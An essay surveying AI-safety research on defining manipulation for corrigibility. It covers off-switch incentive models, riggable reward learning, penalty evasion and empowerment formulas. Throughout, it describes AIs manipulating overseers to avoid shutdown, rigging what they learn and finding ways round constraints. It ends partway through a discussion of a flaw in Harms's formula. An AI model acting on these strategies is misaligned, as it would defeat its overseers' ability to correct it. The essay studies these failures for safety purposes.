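# Can manipulation be defined well enough for AI corrigibility to mean anything?

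## Why an AI open to correction must not manipulate its overseers

An AI is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down and does not work against their efforts to do so. Overseers, whom some writers call "principals", are the people or groups with the right to make such corrections. Corrigibility matters in AI safety because programmers are unlikely to specify a powerful system's goals perfectly the first time, and a corrigible system lets them try again.

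An off switch is the simplest case. Suppose an AI would get more done if it kept running, but its overseer has a button that stops it. The AI can disable the button, say by rewriting the shutdown code, or talk the overseer out of wanting to press it. An engineer can detect the sabotage by testing the button. But if the AI persuades the overseer, the button still works and the overseer is content, which is also what we would see if the AI were safe.

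Corrigibility seems to require a ban on manipulation, meaning the kinds of influence on a person's beliefs, preferences or choices that people consider illegitimate. The legitimate counterpart is counsel, which informs or advises a person and may well change what they want. The line between the two is hard to define.

### The conditions of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion with four conditions:

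1. The AI must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must preserve their ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself, so any agent it creates has to be corrigible too.

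An AI that reports a broken button changes what its programmers believe and, ideally, what they do next. The ban on manipulation therefore cannot ban all influence.

The usual explanation of why an AI would manipulate people starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. Researchers use one to represent what a person wants or what an AI pursues (Soares and colleagues call theirs a utility function). A policy is a complete rule for what the AI does in each situation, and training or planning favours policies that score well. If programmers replace the reward function an AI maximises, the AI will usually score worse by the original one. It then has an influence incentive, meaning that it scores better by changing a person than by leaving them as they were. Judging whether the AI changed someone requires a comparison. A common choice is the inaction baseline, also called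 the null policy, which is what would have happened, including what the person would have come to want, if the AI had done nothing.

Soares and colleagues study this problem in a small model. The AI acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. It gets its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ordinary work is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. Behaving normally then brings an average of 6. A manipulative act that lowers the value of ordinary work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten brings 8.3, so the AI manipulates. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 30, normal behaviour brings 20, but the AI can get 27.9 by using an equally costly act to frighten the programmers into a nine-in-ten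 chance of pressing. Both incentives disappear only when shutdown is worth about as much as ordinary work.

Keeping that balance in richer settings is hard. If the AI is shut down, the correction the paper examines gives it the score it would have expected had nobody pressed the button. This removes the simple incentives above but creates stranger ones. If an AI foresees that its programmers will shut it down in response to what it considers very good news, it gains by modifying them so that they won't.

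The model does not define manipulation and includes only actions that take some effort and change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that fitting this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an AI that takes extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible, and thereby reassures its programmers, fits the description without manipulating anyone.

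They also reject the obvious remedy of penalizing manipulation. A penalty leaves the original incentive in place, so the AI searches for "exotic ways of affecting the programmer's beliefs" that its wording doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never has the incentive. That seems right, but designers still need a definition, because removing the incentive to manipulate while keeping the AI informative requires knowing how manipulating differs from informing.

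The gap was still there eight years later. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a chatbot whose training rewards it for how long a person talks to it. It can shape the conversation so that the person never asks to stop, or open a new chat window when they do. The paper summarizes corrigibility as following the overseer's instructions without "inappropriately" influencing the overseer, a definition that depends largely on what counts as inappropriate. Its formal substitute sets three conditions: the AI shuts down on request, it ensures that the human makes the request whenever letting it continue would be worse for them in expectation, and it never puts itself in a position where shutting it down does net harm. Such an AI cannot use threats or lies to escape shutdown. But as Carey and Everitt point out, it could still manipulate the human's mood, preferences or other instructions,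 provided it also does enough good. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

### What philosophers have proposed

Philosophers have tried to define manipulation between humans, mostly without AI in mind. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups their accounts into three rough families. In its running example, Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons, so he turns to charm, nagging, guilt, exaggeration, or making her doubt her own judgement. A good definition should count most of these tactics as manipulation, but not ordinary advice.

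On one family of accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this fits an imaginary kind of subliminal advertising that works without any thought by the viewer, but it misses everything Irving does, because Tonya deliberates throughout. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a popular looser version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers misdirection and the exploitation of cognitive biases, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. A still looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

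Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, identifies a further problem with the hidden-influence account. If influence no longer counts as manipulation once it is exposed, the burden shifts to the victims, who must learn to spot it. That is a poor way to divide the work between an overseer and an AI that is much better at persuasion.

The second idea is that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, for example by causing a false belief or a feeling that does not suit the situation. Iago does this to Othello. Theorists disagree over whether the belief, desire or emotion must actually be faulty or only faulty in the manipulator's view. This matters because corrigibility is meant for cases where the AI is wrong. If the manipulator's view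 decides, an AI that sincerely but wrongly thinks its own shutdown would be a disaster does not trick its overseers when it makes them equally afraid of it.

The pressure account explains nagging and emotional blackmail better, because neither needs a trick. A doctor who lets a patient see how annoying a refusal would be is neither arguing nor coercing, but makes it awkward for the patient to say no. Most defenders of this account claim only that some manipulation is pressure. Noggle's Mistake Account (2025) tries to combine trickery and pressure. It holds that trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether pressure works that way is disputed. Shlomo Cohen (2025) gives up on necessary and sufficient conditions and treats manipulation as a cluster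 of features, with no sharp boundary between it and innocent influence. If Cohen is right, people can still recognise the clear cases, but engineers have no formula to put into a reward function.

Few philosophers define manipulation simply as wrongful influence, because that definition doesn't help anyone work out which influence is wrongful.

### An account that fits machines

Many of these accounts rely on the manipulator's intentions, and it is unclear whether an AI has any. Klenk describes software that tests versions of a web page and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The winning version may be full of manipulative design even though nobody chose it for that reason. We also can't identify manipulation from the output alone, because a sentence like "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint.

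On Klenk's alternative, the indifference view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its means are not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. "Aim" here can mean function, so the view applies to systems without minds. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), a short statement of the view, uses the example of YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos for their effect on viewing, regardless of whether they give the viewer any reason to watch.

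The view handles the off-switch case rather well. An AI that picks whichever message is most likely to stop the overseer from switching it off is manipulating, even if that message is a sound argument, because the AI would have sent an unsound one had that worked better. But applying the test requires knowing why the AI chose its message. Klenk suggests comparing the chosen message with the one the system would have picked in order to reveal reasons, and concedes that what it takes to reveal reasons needs to be specified further. The view also risks classing far too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

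### Four axes and their difficulties

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to apply all this to AI. It identifies four axes on which definitions of manipulation depend (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and finds a difficulty in each, but it offers no definition.

An AI has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by diagramming the causal routes from the AI's actions to its reward and checking whether any of them runs through a person. But an AI may never act on an incentive, and a randomly initialised system with no incentive has a tiny chance of behaving in a maximally manipulative way. The diagrams also assume clean boundaries between a person's beliefs, their preferences and the AI itself, which the AI's own representation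 of the world may lack. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so incentives are probably the most useful axis for prevention, whether or not they belong in a definition of manipulation.

Including intent in the definition of manipulation would separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Without it, a system that once takes a covert and harmful action while exploring at random would count as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues count an AI as intending an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They make no claim about consciousness. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent in this sense, and the leading proposals require access to a model of the world that is hard to extract from a language model's network.

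In their view, manipulation probably has to be covert. If someone knows about an influence, it is persuasion when they agree to it and coercion when they do not, though Irving's nagging does not fit comfortably into either category. It is less clear what has to stay hidden, since people may not know how an AI decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. Asking them is not much help, because the question itself can prompt a yes, and even the designers do not fully understand what the system is doing.

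Judging whether an influence harmed someone openly involves values, because the answer depends on what the result is compared with. If people are compared with their initial state, every significant change counts as a harm, even though people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. Other researchers use a version of the inaction baseline and compare with "natural shifts", the changes a person would have gone through without the system. Carroll and colleagues object that this only makes the value judgement less visible. People might have become more polarised without the system, and that would hardly make polarisation the right standard. It is also unclear whether the absence of a recommender system means a random feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

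One solution is to count all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a maths tutoring system that learns to order exercises so that pupils improve. By design, the system has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless without that incentive. This definition would classify it as manipulative even if the pupil had asked for the service.

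A rule that forbids only false statements is too narrow to prevent manipulation. If I want to keep you off a flight, I can tell you about real, recent plane crashes and leave you with a false impression of the danger. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that, in a formal game, an AI will keep its off switch available. The paper works from a list of five requirements for shutdown, with no separate clause on manipulation, and gives the AI five scores in strict order of priority. The score for switch access depends on whether pressing the switch would work, so it does not fall if the AI talks an overseer out of pressing it. Another score rewards the AI only if every sentence it utters is true, and the plane-crash reports would meet that condition. The low-impact score measures departures from a baseline in which the AI does nothing, but whether it would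 register a change in what the overseer wants depends on what the designer chooses to measure.

Non-manipulation is much harder to define because overseers can change their minds for good reasons. An overseer who learns from the AI that a plan is dangerous, for example, ought to want something different afterwards. If the designer recorded what the overseer wanted at the start and forbade the AI to change it, the AI could not give such advice. But once the AI may change the overseer's preferences, the designer needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have argued that this requires knowing human values first. The question is whether one can specify non-manipulation without assuming that the overseer's preferences are fixed.

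## The case that manipulation cannot be defined before human values are known

Stuart Armstrong argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that for a powerful AI making long-term decisions, telling good changes in an overseer's preferences from bad ones amounts to working out what humans value, and that corrigibility adds little once the AI has done this.

The argument starts with an example in which an ageing billionaire, deciding how to split his money among his grandnephews, asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to go through them all, so the valet can influence the will in one grandnephew's favour by putting flattering pictures of him on top. That would plainly be manipulation. It would be better to bring a representative selection, and better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on and choose photographs relevant to that.

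But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Should the valet coax him? What if only manipulative techniques would get him to admit it? Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants the decision he would have made in his prime, but is badly mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could try to keep the present man in control, or the man he used to be, or the man he thinks he used to be, and each choice would call for a different selection of photographs.

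In a second version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes one good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress low administrative costs, health, animals or the needs of people close to home. All of these fit the billionaire's half-formed values, but each would shape those values differently. He has asked for a lesson, and none of the possible lessons is obviously neutral.

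### Methods or outcomes

One way to rule out bad influence is to list forbidden methods, such as trickery, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid these. But if it can convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation, it can lead people to the same conclusions without using any method on the list.

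The alternative is to judge influence by whether the person ends up with the beliefs and values they should have, which requires knowing what those are. Armstrong allows that the AI might not need a complete answer. It could accept a range of outcomes, or work out that the person should value "what's hidden in this safe" without knowing what the safe contains. Even so, it would have to do nearly all the work of establishing human values, and its designers could then simply have it pursue them.

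The argument against lists depends on how persuasive the AI is. If an AI had ordinary powers of persuasion and was held to honest methods, it could not persuade an overseer of just anything, so a list would still be useful. Armstrong more or less grants this, and recommends partial measures for AIs that serve as advisers while people work out what they value. For example, designers can make an AI indifferent to certain changes in people, train it to give accurate and informative answers, or have a second AI reveal what the first left out. Armstrong thinks these measures can at best turn manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process".

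Defining manipulation by its methods or its outcomes also leaves out motive. Paul Christiano, whose alignment proposals Armstrong was criticising, replied that overseers can ask an AI what it is trying to achieve. Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say it was helping the billionaire write his will.

Another participant in that discussion, Wei Dai, described a harder case, in which the AI has no bad motive. It believes you ought to value something you currently don't, tells you so, and offers to lay out the arguments on both sides. But it gives some kinds of moral argument too much weight, and its effort to make the arguments easy to follow also makes them very convincing. You question it, it answers honestly, and you still end up with the wrong value. Spotting the fault requires knowing how much weight those arguments deserve, which is itself a question about values.

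### The child who picks a parent

Armstrong, with Leike and other colleagues, later formalised part of this worry in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They study an AI that learns its reward function from people while already acting on what it has learned. The AI can then optimise the answers people give.

In their running example, a child does not know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well at, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". What happens next depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

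| What the child expects | Average score if it asks the mother | Average score if it asks the father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Their answers are independent, and each is equally likely to say either | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

If the child knows that its parents would give different answers, it asks the mother and gets the answer it wanted. It is supposed to be learning what to do with its life, but it is actually choosing by deciding whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if no policy the AI could choose would change the reward function it ends up with on average. The processes in the other two rows of the table are unriggable.

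The stronger property is uninfluenceability. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the reward function, or at least the probability of each candidate, so that the AI's observations only help it find out which environment it is in. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is the history of everything the AI has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The AI's actions affect how much it learns about μ. They have no effect on P(R | μ), which links each environment to a reward function.

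When the parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child can ask either one to discover a fact about what they both think. There is no such fact if their answers are independent. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make banking the right career with certainty, and asking the father would do the same for medicine, but no single fact about that world could make both answers correct.

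An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

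The theorem linking the two properties shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that every unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. Equivalent processes give the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. The uninfluenceable version can be rather artificial. To reproduce the child with independent parents, it has to use composite goals, such as one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's in the world where both parents say "banker".

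A riggable process can make an AI act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with. It still asks her, because 10 points minus 1 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Yet under both the banker and the doctor reward functions, asking the mother scores lower than asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The agents could ask a parent which of two careers to pursue. An agent that could predict both parents would say "doctor" learned not to ask. Until it asked, its rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 points under those rules. Under the doctor's reward function it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. The equivalent in AI oversight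 would be an AI that avoids hearing a correction it can predict.

### What has to be fixed in advance

To be safe from this, an AI needs a fact about preferences that its actions cannot change. Parents who agree supply one, but an overseer whose wishes depend on what the AI tells them may not. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the 2020 results, Armstrong adds that observable facts do not establish preferences on their own, so designers have to specify how the AI should infer what people want from what they say and do.

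A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still get human preferences wrong. Armstrong imagines an AI that must find out from two guards, one of whom always lies, whether humans prefer cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, the process is uninfluenceable, even though the guard may be the liar. If it first works out which guard is truthful and then asks, the process is riggable. An AI that finds death easier to provide could put off the question indefinitely, or take control of the truthful guard and force a different answer.

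A commenter on the post pointed out that the condition doesn't necessarily protect the person either. Suppose designers fix the reward function from the start, so that the AI is rewarded for how much its human teacher smiles. The AI cannot influence what it learns, because it has nothing to learn, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Uninfluenceability therefore cannot define non-manipulation.

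Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the AI pursues the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. Suppose an AI is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody will have written in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the function itself. If it is told instead to maximise what the person would have written had the AI never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

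The remedy assumes that the designer can pick a suitable default. In the grid experiments the default was to walk straight to the mother, which amounts to deciding beforehand that the mother is right. The remedy also assumes that someone can define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues say that ruling out influence requires "that much be sorted out rigorously in advance", and that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for corrigibility, which is attractive mainly because designers don't expect to get everything right in advance.

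Still, the result is weaker than the claim that one must know human values first. The designer has to point to a fact about preferences, but does not have to know what that fact is. The mathematics rules out leaving the fact open for the AI to settle.

### Why a penalty doesn't help

Penalising whatever a rough definition of manipulation covers may not be enough, because an AI whose best plan is penalised is likely to turn to the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-authored the work of Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. The objection that Soares and colleagues raised to such penalties is an example of it.

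If a rule forbids the valet to put flattering photographs on top, it can tell a warm story about the favoured nephew instead. If the rule also forbids the story, the valet can ask a question that prompts the billionaire to tell it himself. A rule broad enough to block every such workaround would probably stop the valet from bringing any photographs at all.

MIRI restated the argument in 2025, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One essay there, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, argues that the problem comes from intelligence itself. Solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting round obstacles, and the same kind of thinking finds ways round a programmer's constraints. MIRI therefore calls corrigibility "anti-natural". Designers can try to make the AI stop thinking this way whenever someone is correcting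 it, but MIRI expects such exceptions to be fragile.

In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), another part of the supplement, MIRI regrets calling its early research topic the "shutdown problem" and says that "preference-learning problem" would have been a better name. An AI that adjusts its preferences by observing people might manipulate them into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy, much as the child picks the more convenient parent. Or it might work out where its learning would eventually lead, go straight there, and ignore people who protest that they set up the learning incorrectly. The second failure is also a problem for Armstrong's position, because an AI designed to learn human values could fail this way.

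Several commenters object that MIRI's formal work covers only AIs that maximise an expected score, a model that fits neither people nor language models well. One of them would want about twenty papers, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way, before sharing MIRI's confidence. This is a fair criticism of the claim that corrigibility runs against intelligence in general. But the point about penalties requires fewer assumptions, since it holds for any AI that searches hard for ways to reach a result, as long as its objective still rewards that result.

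### A concept built on free will

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suspects that manipulation has no precise definition. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that the everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's wants have no causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed presses it because he wants to, we attribute the press to Ahmed's will and don't look for an earlier cause.

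But wants do have causes, including biology, upbringing and circumstances. The better an observer can predict them, the harder it is to say where Ahmed's will ends and outside influence begins. A sufficiently capable AI might see people roughly as we see rocks we are trying to balance, as things that respond predictably to a push.

Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. People who are good at changing what others want generally use that skill fully and think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI that has its own goal but sincerely wants to follow norms and avoid manipulating anyone might likewise gradually shift people's norms towards that goal and regard every step as helpful advice.

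Byrnes holds that people do not really know what they want in the long run and are still working it out. If he is right, there may be no settled values for an AI to learn, which would also undermine the plan of learning human values first.

One way to avoid having to define manipulation would be to build an AI that is indifferent to what we conclude. It would give us relevant information without aiming to change our desires, even if they changed as a result. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions quite well but would make the AI bad at its most important job, which is to discover true and surprising things, especially about the safety of more advanced AI, and explain them to us. To explain something hard, a teacher has to notice where the listener is confused and try again in another way. The teacher is then optimising for what the listener will believe, and beliefs affect desires. Byrnes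 therefore expects an indifferent AI to be incomprehensible or unhelpful. The argument concerns future AI with motives loosely modelled on the human brain's, and Byrnes declines to say how far it applies to language models.

### Replies to Byrnes

Some commenters on Byrnes's post doubt that free will has much to do with manipulation. In one commenter's account of deception, which doesn't mention free will, A tells H falsehoods or partial truths, H predictably forms a wrong belief, and H's resulting action serves A's preferences. Byrnes concedes that particular examples need not involve free will. The commenter's account covers lies and selective reporting, but it doesn't cover a lesson about charities, which could change the billionaire's values without giving him a false belief.

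Another commenter argues indirectly that a definition of manipulation must exist. A general intelligence has to split problems into parts, and it would achieve nothing if the processes working on those parts manipulated one another. Any such mind must therefore contain some workable form of non-manipulation. Byrnes replies that people keep their larger goal in the back of their mind while they work on a part, so they don't need anything so elaborate. Even if the commenter is right, the parts of a mind serve a goal the mind already has, whereas the billionaire is still forming his.

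A better reply to the argument about teaching is that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood everything and still disagreed, it would leave them alone. This would let the AI teach persistently, and it seems to answer much of Byrnes's case against indifference. But the AI would still have to choose what to explain and in what order, as the valet has to choose photographs, and that choice may decide what someone concludes if their values are only half formed.

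Several of the other suggestions also depend on human values. One commenter would count persuasion as counsel if it is for the person's own good. Another proposes that an AI should avoid changes of opinion that people regard as illegitimate. Many people refuse heroin, for example, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more. This commenter expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values, which is close to what Armstrong claimed.

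The most practical reply is that people can decide case by case what counts as manipulation. An overseer tells the AI not to do anything the overseer would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases for a ruling. This requires no general definition, and the result should be good enough.

A critic responds by imagining an AI that also has a slight fondness for pink ponies. It looks for the way of talking to the overseer that produces the most ponies without drawing an objection. The overseer might approve every step and yet, by their original standards, have been badly manipulated. The AI could also ensure that nobody asks the awkward question, or that someone other than the overseer asks it. The defender replies that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to respect it and would not want to evade it. The critic and the defender are imagining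 different AIs, and the defender admits that training one with the right motive would not be easy.

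## The case that an AI can learn not to manipulate

In a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano argues that an AI can learn corrigibility under human supervision, along with other habits of good reasoning, and that getting it roughly right may be enough. He doesn't expect anyone to specify it in a simple and usable form, and doesn't think anyone needs to.

The AI he has in mind does what its overseer wants in the short term, which includes being able to correct it. When the overseer presses the off switch, the AI turns off because that is what the overseer prefers at that moment. Unlike the designs that Soares and colleagues studied, it doesn't need a delicate balance between the value of working and the value of shutting down.

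The same arrangement is supposed to rule out manipulation. In one version, the AI predicts how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" before it acts. If it is considering an action because the action would mislead the overseer, it should easily predict that the overseer would object. Christiano argues that recognizing when someone is being misled is easier than inventing a way to mislead them, so an AI clever enough to deceive people should also be clever enough to see that they would mind. He expects these predictions to improve as AIs become more capable.

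Christiano also thinks that a roughly corrigible AI would help its overseers make it more corrigible. An AI with a distorted copy of someone's values would normally pass the distortion on to any successor it built. A corrigible AI can predict that its overseers would want the distortion fixed, even if it can't locate it. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam. He grants that learned corrigibility offers no protection if the learning fails in unfamiliar situations, and he gave about 50–50 odds that a clean concept of corrigibility exists.

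### Asking the AI what it wants

Christiano proposed a test in his 2018 reply to Armstrong in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*. The overseer asks the AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI answers that it wants the overseer to believe some claim, the overseer explains that the AI shouldn't try to influence people in ways they don't currently endorse. A corrigible AI then changes its behaviour.

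A dishonest AI could give a false answer, so the overseer asks related questions and looks for inconsistencies. To avoid being caught, the AI would have to maintain an elaborate set of consistent lies. Christiano hopes there are no unclear cases between an AI that does this and one that doesn't, even though there are many between advice and manipulation. He adds that the definition might be reasonable even if nobody runs the test in most cases.

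Rohin Shah, another commenter, applied the same idea to Armstrong's valet, who has to teach a billionaire what makes a good charity. He thought almost any lesson would be corrigible if the valet had no ulterior motive. Stressing administrative costs is fine if the valet has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not if the valet just wants charities that are easier to compare. Ideally, the valet would describe the ways the billionaire could be convinced and ask which he endorses.

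Wei Dai's honest AI would pass the test because it has nothing to hide, even though it gives some moral arguments too much weight and talks its overseer into a mistake. Dai then asked whether an AI should be corrigible to the overseer as they were at the start or as they are now. If the AI should be corrigible to the original overseer, the basin of attraction disappears, because nothing pushes the AI back towards what that person believed before the conversation. The basin may exist if the AI should be corrigible to the current overseer, but the AI can move it by changing what the overseer believes.

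Christiano chose the current overseer. He accepted that the AI can move the basin, and said the goal is for the AI to change people's values in the way they want, leaving them no worse off than if they had reflected without it. People who have to settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without the AI's help, and he wasn't hoping to remove that risk.

Dai also worried that small errors in the AI's idea of how someone wants to change could compound, and that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop. For those people, the outcome would depend mostly on what the AI tends to do. Dai was asking for an AI at least as competent in moral philosophy as in persuasion, which is a much weaker requirement than never making moral errors.

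Christiano agreed that these were open problems, but considered them separate from corrigibility and much less urgent. Dai expected superintelligent AIs to mediate most conversations between people, and therefore to affect values far more than any other change in communications technology. Christiano answered that compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion had plausibly changed people's values more than AI will, and in ways people never endorsed.

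I think Dai has the stronger argument here. Christiano's approach does protect against an AI that is trying to steer its overseer, but it protects much less against one that is merely persuasive and slightly wrong. The overseer can't instruct that AI on a matter they haven't worked out themselves.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, shares Christiano's view that corrigibility is a simpler target than human values, but he doubts that it would emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In Corrigibility as Singular Target (2024), he proposes training for corrigibility directly and for nothing else. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that an AI that also has a goal such as curing cancer has a reason to resist being interrupted.

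On the podcast Doom Debates, Harms compared a corrigible AI to a good personal assistant, who brings decisions back to the boss and passes on information the boss may have missed.

To make this precise, Harms tried to measure how much power a person has. His idea is that people are powerful if their values shape the world through what they deliberately do. He starts with "local power", which belongs to a person with particular values in a particular situation:

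localPower(v) = E[v(outcome of a, given v′)] − E[v(outcome of a′, given v′)]

The person's values, v, give every outcome a score, and v′ is another set of values drawn at random. The action a is one the person would take with values v, and a′ is one they would take with values v′. E means the average. "Given v′" means that anybody who could read the person's mind would find v′ there, so v can affect the outcome only through the action. Local power is therefore how much better the outcome is on average, scored by v, when the person acts on their own values than when they act on random ones.

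Harms's example is Queen Alice, who scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her orders came from random values, each food would be equally likely to arrive, and her meal would be worth 13.3 on average, which is the figure to subtract. Careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. Perfect servants always bring what she ordered. A third set of servants ignore her orders, read her body language and serve whatever she most wants.

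| Alice's servants | Average value of what she eats | Her local power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careless | 44.5 | About 31 |
| Perfect | 70 | About 57 |
| Read her wishes and ignore her orders | 80 | 0 |

Alice eats best in the last case but has no power. In both halves of the formula, the servants see random wishes, and since they ignore her orders, the two halves are equal. This result makes sense if the aim is to keep people in charge, because Alice couldn't correct these servants if they misread her.

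The measure also blocks one kind of manipulation. Suppose pizza is the easiest food to supply, so the AI makes Alice order pizza regardless of what she wants. Her orders no longer depend on her values, so her power falls to zero. The AI therefore gains nothing by choosing her answer for her, whereas the child in Armstrong's example of the two parents could gain by choosing the answer.

### Why empowerment isn't enough

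An AI that cared only about Alice's power would still be willing to brainwash her. Harms averages local power over all the values she might have, giving simpler ones more weight, regardless of which she actually has. He did this on purpose, because if the average used her likely values, the AI could raise its score by making them more random. But the AI also loses nothing by replacing her values, and it would replace them if new ones somehow left her more powerful.

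So Harms multiplied empowerment by a second term:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the inaction baseline, and empowerment is how much the policy raises Alice's expected power above that baseline. P(V | π) is the probability of her having each possible set of values if the AI follows the policy. The similarity term is 1 if her values are just as they would have been under the baseline, and approaches 0 as they diverge. To take invented figures, a policy that adds 50 points of power but has a similarity of 0.2 scores 10. A gentler one that adds 20 points with a similarity of 0.9 scores 18.

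Harms said from the start that this was a stopgap. It discourages the AI from talking to Alice about the history of philosophy, which might change her values in ways she would welcome. It could even lead the AI to brainwash her into unlearning something it had taught her. One reader pointed out that it also stops the AI from protecting her against other manipulators. If a propagandist would have changed her values had the AI done nothing, the AI scores best by letting that happen or by making the same change itself.

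Harms agreed, and suggested making the comparison over a much shorter period. He imagined an AI with a tiny chance of freezing for a minute. The baseline then becomes what Alice would value if it froze right now, which is roughly what she values already. An AI built this way could give her a fortress against propagandists if she asked for one. But he admitted that it would still need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disturbing them. It could learn this as it went along, so its designers wouldn't have to supply it in advance.

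In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes objected that the stopgap was worse than Harms realised, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that the term covers only terminal values, meaning what a person wants for its own sake. The AI can tell you that the shop is closed, which changes your plans but not what you care about. It shouldn't change how much you care about pigs by telling you intense stories about their suffering.

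Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that he might have overstated the point. He still doesn't know how to give such an abstract distinction to the kind of AI he works on. Harms's reply does keep most everyday advice from counting as manipulation, but it doesn't help with the pig example. The formula counts the change against the AI even if the stories are true and Alice is glad to have heard them.

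### The minus sign

In 2025 Harms found a worse mistake, in the part of the formula that measures power. The second half is subtracted, so the AI can raise its score by making that half's value very low.

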